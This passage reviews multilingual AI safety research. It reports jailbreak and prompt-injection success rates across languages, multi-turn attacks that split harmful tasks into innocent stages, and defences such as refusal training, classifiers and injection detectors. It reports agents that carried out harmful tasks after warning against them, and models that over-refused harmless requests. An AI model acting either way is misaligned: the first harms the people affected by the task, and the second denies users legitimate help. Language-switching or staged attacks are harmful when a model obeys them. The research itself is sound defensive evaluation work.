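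What an agent says can also differ from what it does. In a joint exercise by government safety institutes, described below, Korean testers saw some agents warn against a harmful task and then carry it out. Other agents called a harmful tool and then refused in their last message, so a judge who read only that message would have counted the response as safe. For this reason, *Lumen-bench* (2026), a test of 30 models in five languages, scores verbal refusals and tool use separately.

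An agent can also look secure because it doesn't act. In tests for *Render Before Reading*, no injection succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 under its default instructions, but it often put off financial actions because details were missing. The researchers therefore instructed it to act without asking for clarification.

### How low ability can look like security

Poor language skills can have the same effect. In this invented example, a tester gives an agent 100 ordinary tasks in English and the same 100 in Lao. Each task requires the agent to open a web page that contains a planted instruction.

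| | English | Lao |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed when there is no attack | 90 | 30 |
| Pages opened | 95 | 35 |
| Planted instructions carried out | 19 | 14 |
| Attack success rate | 19% | 14% |
| Planted instructions carried out, as a share of pages opened | 20% | 40% |

Once it had opened the page, the agent obeyed planted instructions twice as often in Lao, although its lower attack success rate makes it look safer. If the developer improved the agent's Lao enough for it to open 95 pages, and nothing else changed, the attack success rate would rise to 38%.

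Reporting task success next to the attack success rate, as AgentDojo does, would show that the agent completes only 30 of its 100 tasks in Lao. The last row of the table goes further, but it has its own bias, because the 35 pages the agent opened in Lao may belong to the easiest tasks, where planted instructions are also easiest to follow. A fairer comparison would use only tasks the agent can complete in both languages. For harmful requests, the equivalent control is a set of harmless tasks that need the same kinds of tools.

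### Security tasks in twelve languages

*MAPS* took its 400 security tasks from the Agent Security Benchmark, an English set that tests agents with planted instructions, tampered memories and misused tools. It translated them into eleven languages with Google Translate, then revised the translations with a language model. The tools and documents stayed mainly in English. Native speakers judged 97% of a sample of the translated security tasks usable, but the published ratings do not include Chinese.

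The table shows attack success rates in percent. In the middle column, software translated each prompt into English before the agent saw it.

| Language | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 mini, translated into English first | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 32.7 | – | 48.2 |
| Chinese | 58.7 | 35.5 | 44.7 |
| Portuguese | 57.0 | 30.5 | 63.8 |
| Japanese | 56.0 | 49.0 | 48.9 |
| Hindi | 55.0 | 48.0 | 63.3 |
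| Korean | 53.0 | 44.2 | 57.0 |
| Arabic | 42.5 | 42.5 | 51.6 |
| Hebrew | 40.5 | 48.0 | 57.1 |
| German | 40.0 | 38.7 | 65.0 |
| Russian | 39.5 | 37.2 | 61.5 |
| Italian | 39.2 | 35.5 | 59.2 |
| Spanish | 39.2 | 35.7 | 57.6 |

Attacks on GPT-5 mini succeeded more often in every other language than in English, at an average rate of 47.3%. The amount of data in a language does not explain how the languages rank, since the rate is far higher in Portuguese than in Spanish and in Chinese than in Hebrew. The ranking also depends on the model, as Chinese had the highest rate for GPT-5 mini but the lowest for Qwen2. *MAPS* attributes the low rate to Qwen2's strong training in Chinese. Small differences between languages for Qwen2 mean little, because its English rate is 53.4% in a second set of results, apparently for the same agent.

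Translating the prompts into English first lowered GPT-5 mini's average to 40.4%, closing about half the gap. The rate fell slightly below the English one in Portuguese but rose in Hebrew, so translation does not reliably lower it.

Lower ability in a language did not protect GPT-5 mini from attacks here. On a separate set of everyday research questions, an agent using the same model answered 55.3% correctly in English and an average of 46.2% in the other languages. Across the eleven languages, accuracy on those questions was almost uncorrelated with the model's attack success rate (0.02). But the research questions and the security tasks used different agents, and *MAPS* does not report how often the agent completed the legitimate part of the security tasks, a control that the Lao example shows is needed.

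The paper is also unclear about whether it translated the attacks. One passage describes the adversarial prompts as preserved exactly, while another describes them as direct translations. If they stayed in English, the agent followed English injections more often when its user wrote in another language. That would be the opposite of the pattern in XIH-Bench, where models resisted better when the two languages differed. If the paper translated the attacks, translation helped the attacker, which it rarely did in the tests of hidden instructions described earlier.

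### Harmful tasks pursued over several turns

The security tasks above use attacks fixed in advance. *Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) instead tested a user who persists and adapts to the agent's replies. It used 44 tasks from AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks for agents, each in four wordings, for a total of 176 versions. For each version, Gemini 3 Pro wrote up to ten plans that split the task into stages behind an innocent cover story. A second model, Qwen3-Next, then pursued each plan for up to ten turns in English, Chinese, French, Ukrainian, Hindi, Urdu or Telugu.

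Each cell of the table gives two measures of the outcome, both out of 100. The first is the attack success rate, the share of the 176 tasks for which a judge model marked the agent as having completed every stage of at least one plan. The second is the AgentHarm score, which comes from hand-written checks on the agent's actions, such as whether it called the right tools in the right order, and gives credit for partial completion.

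| Language | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 44.3 / 33.8 | 59.7 / 50.9 | 85.2 / 72.6 |
| Chinese | 46.6 / 31.8 | 60.2 / 51.0 | 85.2 / 75.1 |
| French | 50.6 / 37.6 | 64.2 / 50.6 | 89.2 / 72.0 |
| Ukrainian | 50.6 / 37.0 | 65.9 / 51.8 | 84.7 / 75.0 |
| Hindi | 52.8 / 39.8 | 65.3 / 53.2 | 83.0 / 77.6 |
| Urdu | 46.6 / 36.5 | 68.8 / 53.1 | 88.6 / 76.4 |
| Telugu | 49.4 / 40.5 | 61.4 / 51.2 | 80.1 / 74.1 |
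| Any language | 77.3 / 56.9 | 81.8 / 68.4 | 98.9 / 90.8 |

Talokar and colleagues conclude that attacks do not consistently succeed more often in languages with less data, unlike in the early chatbot studies. The results support this, since Telugu's attack success rate ranks near the middle or bottom for every model. But English had the lowest rate for both GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, about 5 percentage points below the average of the other six languages, so a small advantage for English is still plausible for those two models.

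To compare languages more precisely, they estimated a hazard, the chance that a plan succeeds given that all earlier plans for the same task have failed. Dividing the hazard in one language by the hazard in English gives a hazard ratio, where 1 means no difference. For Gemini 3 Flash, the ratio was clearly above 1 in French, Ukrainian and Urdu. For GPT-5.1, no language clearly differed from English. For Qwen3-Next, the ratio was clearly below 1 in Hindi and Telugu, with a 95% interval of 0.44 to 0.74 in Telugu.

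Qwen3-Next's low attack success rate in Telugu seems to reflect low ability rather than better security. Judging from the conversations, the agent often called the right tools but used them imperfectly, so the attacker did not get what the plan required. Such attempts received a high AgentHarm score, slightly above the English one, but did not count as successful attacks. The attacking model may also have been weaker in Telugu, where its messages were the least similar in meaning to the English ones.

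Weaker ability in other languages cannot explain why the languages differed so little overall. On AgentHarm's harmless tasks, Telugu scores were within about 3 points of the English scores for all three models, and the largest drop in any language was 8 points (GPT-5.1 in French). Judging errors are also an unlikely explanation. People checked 260 of the judge's decisions on whether the agent had completed a stage. The judge was correct in 99% of the cases it marked as complete, and it identified 94% of the real completions.

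The any-language rates in the last row reflect extra attempts as well as extra languages, because they allow up to 70 attempts per task, compared with ten in a single language. In English alone, going from five plans to ten raised GPT-5.1's AgentHarm score from 29.7 to 34.1. Successes overlapped heavily across languages. If they had been independent, GPT-5.1's any-language rate would have been about 99% instead of 77.3%, so its refusals on some tasks must be hard to get past in all seven languages.

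Extra attempts also complicate the paper's comparison with single prompts, because the full method's scores use the best of up to ten plans, while the single-prompt scores use one attempt. In English, the AgentHarm score rose from 35.1 with single prompts to 72.7 with the full method for Qwen3-Next, and from 16.0 to 32.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### The safety institutes' joint exercise

After testing chat models together, the safety institutes tested agents for data leakage and fraud. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes these tests, which were in English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. The two unnamed models are a larger closed one (model A) and a smaller open one (model B). The report appeared in January 2026, but the institutes had run the tests by July 2025, when the European Commission published *AI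 Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025).

Each agent got 156 tasks per language, and people labelled the results. The tasks were of three kinds, with different rules for passing:

- In 93 tasks the user asked for something harmful, and the agent passed only by refusing outright.
- In 38 tasks a harmless request led the agent to a planted instruction, and it passed if the injection failed.
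- In 25 tasks the request was harmless but vague or risky, and the agent passed by completing it safely or asking for clarification.

The overall pass rate is therefore not 100% minus the attack success rate. Low ability also affects the three kinds of task differently. Faulty tool calls can make an agent pass an injection task by accident, but they make it fail a harmless task. They do not help it pass a harmful task, because even a partial attempt counts as a failure.

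The table gives pass rates in percent. Where a national team published results only for parts of the set, the figures combine those parts. The Telugu totals are approximate.

| Language | Model A, all tasks | Model B, all tasks | Model A, harmful tasks refused | Model A, injections resisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 57 | 24 | 49 | 66 |
| Japanese | 52 | 25 | 44 | 58 |
| French | 51 | 35 | 43 | – |
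| Swahili | 51 | 20 | 33 | 79 |
| Hindi | 48 | 26 | 41 | 61 |
| Farsi | 47 | 21 | – | – |
| Korean | 40 | 20 | – | – |
| Mandarin | 39 | 27 | 31 | 39 |
| Telugu | 33 | 14 | 22 | 53 |

Seah and colleagues found no consistent pattern across languages and kinds of task. But on the harmful tasks alone, model A refused more often in English than in any other language with separate results. The gap between English (49%) and Telugu (22%) is too large to be chance. Model B was less consistent, and it passed more often in French than in English on all three kinds of task.

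The Korean team tested agents on the same tasks in Korean and English. Fifty cases passed in English and failed in Korean, while nine did the reverse. Agents tended to start work immediately in Korean and more often asked a question first in English.

Model A resisted prompt injections more often in Swahili than in English, although with only 38 tasks the difference could be due to chance. It passed all 13 fraud injection tests in Swahili, compared with four in English and one in Mandarin. The report does not explain why, and under its scoring rules failed tool calls could produce this result as easily as real resistance.

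The Canadian team, which handled Farsi and Telugu, argues that low ability protected the agents from injections in Farsi. When the user was harmless, both models were safer in Farsi than in English, especially on data leakage, but they also had many more failed tool calls. When they followed harmful instructions, they often completed the task in English but only part of it in Farsi. The team expects agents to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language.

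The Telugu results show the same weakness more directly. Model A carried out part of a harmful action in 36% of fraud cases in Telugu and 14% in English. In the data-leakage tasks, the rate of technical failures was 1.3% in English and about 14% in Telugu. Counting only completed harm as success would have made model A look considerably safer in Telugu than the pass rate does.

*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) also finds weaker refusal outside English. It tested ten models on 296 harmful requests in English and six other languages, including Igbo, Lao and Haitian Creole. The average share of requests that reached a tool was 46.9% in English and 67.4% in the other languages. This gap is much larger than the one Talokar and colleagues found, perhaps because several of these languages have less data than Telugu or Urdu. Reaching a tool is also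 easier than finishing a harmful task.

The exercise also measured how often two open models could solve hacking puzzles under different settings, but these cybersecurity tasks did not compare languages. In 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed, the agents had run into faults in the virtual machine, such as missing files. Such faults lower measured ability, just as poor language skills do.

### Translating tools and judging actions

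Testing an agent in another language means deciding how much of its environment to translate. The Farsi, Hindi and Telugu teams left tool names in English, as programmers who speak those languages usually do, and translated the tools' inputs and outputs. This created a new kind of error. For example, a task might give a person's name in Telugu script, and the agent would convert it to Latin letters before searching. The search then failed because the tool had stored the name in Telugu. In one Hindi task, one agent failed because it translated names into English, while the other kept the original names and succeeded.

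These failures are weak evidence about safety, but they change the measured rate. Machine translation made them more likely because every name has to match in the task and all the tools that use it. The institutes recommend having people review the translations. They also recommend adapting details to local life, as the Hindi team did by replacing the Kenyan payment service M-Pesa with Airtel Money.

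Judging was harder than in the chat tests, even though the two language models acting as judges could see the agents' full records, including every tool call. According to *International joint testing exercise*, a summary from UK AISI, the British institute that led the cybersecurity tests, the two models disagreed with people on about 23% and 28% of cases on average. Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili. The judges were usually too lenient. For example, some passed an agent that had started a harmful task and then paused to ask a question, which people counted as partial compliance.

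Such cases show why evaluators still need judgment when they check the environment. They can tell from a mailbox whether the agent sent a forged note, but not whether it stopped because it recognised the harm or because it needed an address. The institutes therefore recommend recording the agent's reasoning and scoring technical failures separately from refusals.

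## What lowers the rates, and what it costs

Developers can lower an attack success rate by training the model further, telling it to check its own answers, or filtering its inputs or outputs. Any of these can also make the model less useful, most obviously through over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. The attack success rate doesn't measure over-refusal, since a model that refused everything would have a rate of zero.

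### What a low rate can hide

Testers measure over-refusal with harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. For example, an employee might ask a chat assistant in Swahili how to word an e-mail about sick leave. That request is similar to one for a forged doctor's note.

In the MSafeTemp results above, GPT-OSS-20B almost never gave a harmful answer, but it refused 31.8% of harmless prompts, compared with 3.5% for Qwen3.5 27B. On the prompts built from WildGuardMix, both models again gave harmful answers less than 1% of the time, but GPT-OSS refused 45.1% of the harmless prompts and Qwen3.5 refused 17.0%. When Neuwinger and colleagues put harmless prompts inside jailbreak wording, GPT-OSS refused 56.0% and Qwen3.5 refused 31.1%, though refusing such strange prompts is easier to justify. The choice of test prompts therefore affects over-refusal rates as well as attack success rates.

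### What English-only training carries over

In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) retrained two Llama 3.1 models that complied with most harmful requests because other developers had removed their refusal direction. They used DPO on pairs of answers in which the preferred answer was always a refusal. One version of each model was trained on 2,889 pairs in English, and another on that many in each of twelve European languages. The table gives average attack success rates, in percent, for two groups of languages. The first group is English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese, and the second is Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

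| Model and languages | Refusals removed | English-only training | Twelve-language training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, first group | 67.2 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Llama 70B, second group | 68.7 | 9.1 | 0.8 |
| Llama 8B, first group | 59.8 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Llama 8B, second group | 59.0 | 3.3 | 6.0 |

Training in English alone prevented most harmful answers in all twelve languages. In the larger model, it left a clear gap between languages, with a harmful answer rate of 19.8% in Slovenian and almost zero in English. Training in all twelve languages closed the gap, but it also used twelve times as much data, which may explain part of the improvement.

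The smaller model did better in the second group with English-only training, but the share of its answers in the user's own language fell by nearly 40% in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. It was probably refusing in English, which is safe but unhelpful to someone who reads only Slovak.

Safety training transfers better from English to other languages than in the other direction. When Krasnodębska and colleagues trained the 8B model in a single language, attacks in Latvian succeeded 6.2% of the time after English training, while attacks in English succeeded 35.0% of the time after Latvian training. This fits the evidence above that models refuse through a mechanism learned mostly in English. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) similarly found that refusal directions calculated from English or Belarusian prompts affected refusal in other languages, while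 those from Bashkir and Tajik had no measurable effect.

None of the training pairs taught the models to answer a harmless request. Krasnodębska and colleagues found that general knowledge barely changed. They also tested fluency, but on everyday prompts such as polite requests, which are too clearly harmless to reveal over-refusal. Neuwinger and colleagues later ran MultiJail on a public Llama model trained with this data and measured an average attack success rate of 0.0% outside English. That score could result from excellent safety training or from a model refusing nearly everything.

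### MULBERE: a 75% cut from a low base

In *MULBERE*, Dunca, Sharma and colleagues (2025) trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model to refuse harmful requests in English, Spanish, Korean, Arabic, Swahili and Amharic in turn. At each step, an algorithm searched for small changes to the model's activations that would produce a harmful answer, and they trained the model to refuse despite those changes. They hoped it would then also refuse jailbreaks it had never seen. After each language, they trained it on ordinary chat data to preserve its general ability.

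Across nine languages, Llama 2's average attack success rate fell by 75%, from 4.1% to 1.0%. The drop is only about three percentage points because the model rarely complied to begin with. The test used plain translated requests rather than crafted jailbreaks, so it does not show whether the model resists the unfamiliar attacks the method is meant to stop.

Rates also fell in the three of the nine languages that were absent from the training, from 5.9% to 0.1% in Greek, from 5.8% to 0.4% in Vietnamese and from 5.5% to 2.0% in Mandarin. The results for Swahili and Amharic mean little because the judge was inaccurate in both languages and the rates were at most 0.5% before training.

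The same method with English data alone raised the rate from 4.7% to 7.0% in English, from 4.5% to 6.1% in Spanish and from 5.5% to 6.9% in Mandarin. Dunca and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to recognise too narrow a set of English attacks. Each language was tested with a sample of 100 requests, so increases this small could also be due to chance.

The 75% figure comes from the better of two versions, which used English chat data. The other version used machine-translated chat data, some of it nonsensical, and lowered the average only to 2.0%. Both versions largely maintained their scores on a knowledge test, but that test does not measure over-refusal.

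### Training on MSafeTemp

Neuwinger and colleagues used much more data and did measure over-refusal. They expanded 2,000 requests from WildGuardMix into 44 languages and fine-tuned four models on a mixture of refusals, answers to harmless prompts and general instructions. They then applied DPO to pairs of answers that mostly came from the fine-tuned model. For Apertus, 53,184 of the 58,272 pairs were for harmless prompts, with a helpful answer as the better one, so this stage mainly taught the model when not to refuse.

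The table shows the results on the HarmBench part of MSafeTemp, which shares no requests with the training data. All figures are percentages averaged over languages.

| Model | Attack success: before | After fine-tuning | After DPO | Harmless refused: before | After fine-tuning | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.3 | 3.0 | 1.4 | 10.3 | 13.4 | 6.3 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 2.3 | 3.0 | 1.3 | 23.2 | 13.5 | 6.0 |
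| Olmo 3 7B | 21.5 | 4.3 | 2.9 | 2.7 | 28.4 | 19.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 14.1 | 5.3 |

Training made both Apertus models safer and less prone to over-refusal. Llama became much safer with little change in over-refusal, while Olmo became safer but refused about seven times as many harmless prompts as before. The attack success rates of Apertus 8B and Llama also fell when two other judges scored the responses, but those judges were not used to check Olmo.

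Training also made the models worse at mathematics. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, Llama's score fell from 84.0% to 68.5% and Apertus 8B's from 63.3% to 51.4%. Neuwinger and colleagues think the quality of the general instruction data may be the cause. If so, better data could prevent much of the decline.

The harmless prompts in the table come from the same template method as the training data, so the table may understate how often the trained models refuse harmless requests. On OR-Bench, a separate English test of over-refusal, Llama's refusal rate rose from 4.6% to 24.8%. However, Neuwinger and colleagues judged about a fifth of the OR-Bench prompts to be harmful, so many of the new refusals may have been correct.

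#### Languages left out of training

HarmBench covers 16 languages that the training data did not. In these languages, Llama's average attack success rate fell from 16.0% to 2.1%, nearly the same as in the 43 other non-English languages (from 16.0% to 2.0%). For Apertus 8B, the rate fell from 11.0% to 2.3% in the languages missing from the training data and from 10.2% to 1.1% in those included.

Some of the 16 languages are closely related to languages in the training data. Bosnian, for example, is very similar to Croatian and Serbian, so improvement there is unsurprising. More distant languages are a harder test, and Apertus did less well in two of them. Its rate fell only from 12.4% to 9.7% in Zulu and from 11.1% to 6.9% in Hausa.

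Training on a language did not always lower its attack success rate either. Olmo's rate in Amharic rose from 5.8% to 23.1%, although the training data included Amharic. Before the training, Olmo may have written too little usable Amharic to give many harmful answers, but the published rates aren't enough to confirm this.

#### Over-refusal by language

An English-only test would have missed Olmo's over-refusal, because the model refused 10.1% of harmless English prompts after both stages of training, compared with 10.3% before.

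| Language | Olmo: attack success before | After | Harmless refused before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 20.3 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 45.1 |
| Estonian | 16.4 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 43.6 |
| Hungarian | 27.3 | 1.7 | 0.2 | 38.9 |
| Korean | 38.6 | 2.8 | 1.1 | 36.2 |
| French | 8.5 | 1.5 | 7.3 | 17.4 |

Olmo went from refusing almost no harmless prompts in Swahili to refusing nearly half. The disputed "harmless" labels described earlier cannot explain why the rate rose so much in Swahili and not at all in English. More likely, Olmo learned to refuse Swahili prompts that sound sensitive without learning to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

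### Training a small part of the model

In *Who Bridges Safety?*, Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tried to limit side effects by changing less than 1% of a model's parameters. They looked for neurons that contribute to refusals, traced the connections between them across layers, and trained only those parts on harmful requests and refusals in several languages. On MultiJail, the attack success rate for Llama 3.1 8B fell from 49.5% to 10.8% in Bengali and from 37.8% to 5.7% in Swahili. Scores on mathematics and knowledge tests barely changed.

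The choice of parts to train mattered much less for Llama than for Qwen3 8B. In Llama, training equally large parts chosen at random lowered the average rate from 31.9% to 9.0%, compared with 5.0% for the selected parts. In Qwen3 8B, the rates were 26.9% for random parts and 8.3% for selected ones.

Training also lowered attack success rates in languages missing from the training data. When Miao and colleagues left out each of five languages in turn, Gemma 2 9B's average rate in the missing language still fell from 10.1% to 3.9%.

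The starting rates in this study are unusually high. Neuwinger and colleagues, using a different judge, measured only 4.3% for the same Llama model on MultiJail's three low-resource languages, so the two studies' rates after mitigation are not comparable.

### Having the model or a classifier check the answer

Developers can also add a check without retraining the model. Atil and colleagues, whose jailbreak results appear above, compared two such defences in ten languages. The first is a prompt that tells the model to verify its own answer. The table shows how it affects the success rate, in percent, of the jailbreak that combines rules with adversarial text, calculated from the improvements they reported.

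| Model | English | Bengali | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.0 → 0.5 | 82.0 → 25.0 | 37.5 → 3.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 13.0 → 0.0 | 47.5 → 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 47.5 → 84.5 | 87.5 → 84.0 | 85.5 → 87.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99.0 → 97.5 | 85.5 → 79.0 | 72.5 → 54.5 |

Self-checking worked well for GPT-4o and Claude, though GPT-4o still gave harmful answers to a quarter of the Bengali requests. It did little for Qwen and made Llama much easier to attack in English. Atil and colleagues conclude that the method suits stronger models, including the large Llama, because those models follow instructions better. Their conclusion holds for Llama on plain requests but not against this jailbreak. Even without a jailbreak, self-checking raised Qwen2.5 7B's attack success rate in English from 11.5% to 27.5%.

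The second defence is a small classifier that checks the finished answer and blocks it if it seems unsafe. Atil and colleagues trained it only on Qwen2.5 7B's answers to plain requests, then tested it on answers from all six models. Its best version caught 89% of the unsafe answers to the jailbreak in the table, and 89% of the answers it flagged were unsafe. On other models' answers to plain requests, it again caught 89% of the unsafe ones, but only 55% of the answers it flagged were unsafe.

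These false alarms mattered little in the experiment, since every request was harmful and most of the safe answers were presumably refusals. Neither test included harmless requests, so the results do not show how many useful answers the classifier would block or how often self-checking would make a model refuse needlessly.

### Comparing prompts with known attacks

A filter can also stop a prompt before it reaches the model. Alanova, Minko and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks*, collected 13,811 known attacks in English and used a multilingual embedding model to turn each into a list of numbers, or vector, that represents its meaning. Sentences with the same meaning should get similar vectors in any language, so a Russian translation of a known attack should land near the English original. For a new prompt *x*, the filter calculates

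*s*(*x*) = the highest cosine similarity between *x* and any known attack

and blocks the prompt if *s*(*x*) reaches a threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless prompts.

The filter was tested in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic with three models. The middle column below shows the share of harmful prompts the filter caught when its threshold was set to flag at most 1% of harmless ones. The last column shows the average fall in the number of successful attacks in a separate test with the models.

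| Test set | Caught with at most 1% false alarms | Fall in successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts from the collection that supplied the known attacks | 20–26% | 96% |
| Another set of typical injections and jailbreaks | 78–92% | 50% |
| JailbreakBench, with more varied requests | 14–23% | 44% |
| Aegis 2.0, with the most varied requests | 3–6% | 19% |

A threshold with so few false alarms cannot have produced the 96% fall. For one model in Russian, the published figures imply that only 8 of 500 harmful prompts got past the filter. At a setting that caught 98% of the English attacks in this set, the filter also flagged 80% of the harmless English prompts. The test prompts came from the same collection as the known attacks, which made them easier to recognise.

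In the second set, the filter was better at blocking attacks that would have failed anyway than those that would have succeeded. For Qwen3 4B in Russian, it blocked about 72% of the harmful prompts but only 50 of the 94 (53%) that had succeeded without it. The share of prompts a filter blocks can therefore overstate the protection it gives.

The filter was better at catching translated attacks than new kinds of attack. In the second set, it caught 92% of attacks in English and at least 78% in every translation, but in the last set it caught fewer than 10% even in English. Alanova and colleagues therefore recommend it only as a first layer of defence.

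### Warning the model about an injection

A filter for prompt injections has to examine the documents a model reads as well as the user's prompt. *MIPIAD* (Muhtadi and Tazwar, 2026) describes a detector for English and Bengali (Bangla). It averages two estimates of the probability that a text contains an injection, one from a small fine-tuned language model and one from the short runs of characters in the text. If the average is high, the application adds a security warning to the system instructions but still passes the text to the model.

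The detector caught 89% of injections, but the published scores imply that it also flagged about 11% of harmless texts. This matters because most real documents contain no injection. If 5 of 1,000 guesthouse reviews contained one, the detector would flag four or five of those, along with about 110 harmless reviews.

With the detector, the average attack success rate over seven models fell from 31.1% to 21.2% in English and from 26.0% to 20.2% in Bengali. These falls are much smaller than one might expect from a detection rate of 89%, presumably because models often obeyed the injection despite the warning. Blocking every flagged text would stop more attacks but would also withhold about one harmless text in nine. Warnings alone barely changed the models' average usefulness on harmless tasks.

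The attack success rate is not enough on its own here either. Qwen3.5 9B's rate fell the most, from 41.1% to 10.7% in English and from 45.0% to 32.7% in Bengali. But the share of attacked tasks in which it both resisted the injection and did what the user wanted also fell, from 19% to 2%. In the guesthouse case, the traveller would be safe from the owner's instruction but would rarely get a usable summary.

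### Attacks that do not adapt

All these tests used fixed attacks, chosen without regard to how the defended model would respond. Dunca and colleagues used an adaptive attacker during training, but their test requests were fixed. Muhtadi and Tazwar trained and tested on different categories of attack, which is fairer than reusing the same ones, but all the attacks came from one collection of templates, and the Bengali versions were machine translations. Fixed attacks show whether a defence stops known prompts, but they provide little evidence about how it would fare against an attacker who can see that a prompt has failed and try another.

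An attacker who knew in which language a model was most vulnerable could start with that language. After training on MSafeTemp, Apertus 8B has an average attack success rate of 1.4%, but its rate in Zulu is 9.7%.

An attacker can also keep trying different jailbreaks. Before the MSafeTemp training, Neuwinger and colleagues put the same requests inside ten kinds of jailbreak wording. The first kind succeeded for 27.1% of requests against Apertus 8B, and at least one of the ten succeeded for 64.8%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 20.0% and 60.0%. Training cut the success rate of single jailbreak attempts to 0.2% for Apertus and 0.5% for Llama. However, the training data also contained requests in jailbreak wording, and Neuwinger and colleagues did not repeat the ten-attempt test on the trained models. They leave attacks that adapt over several messages to future work.
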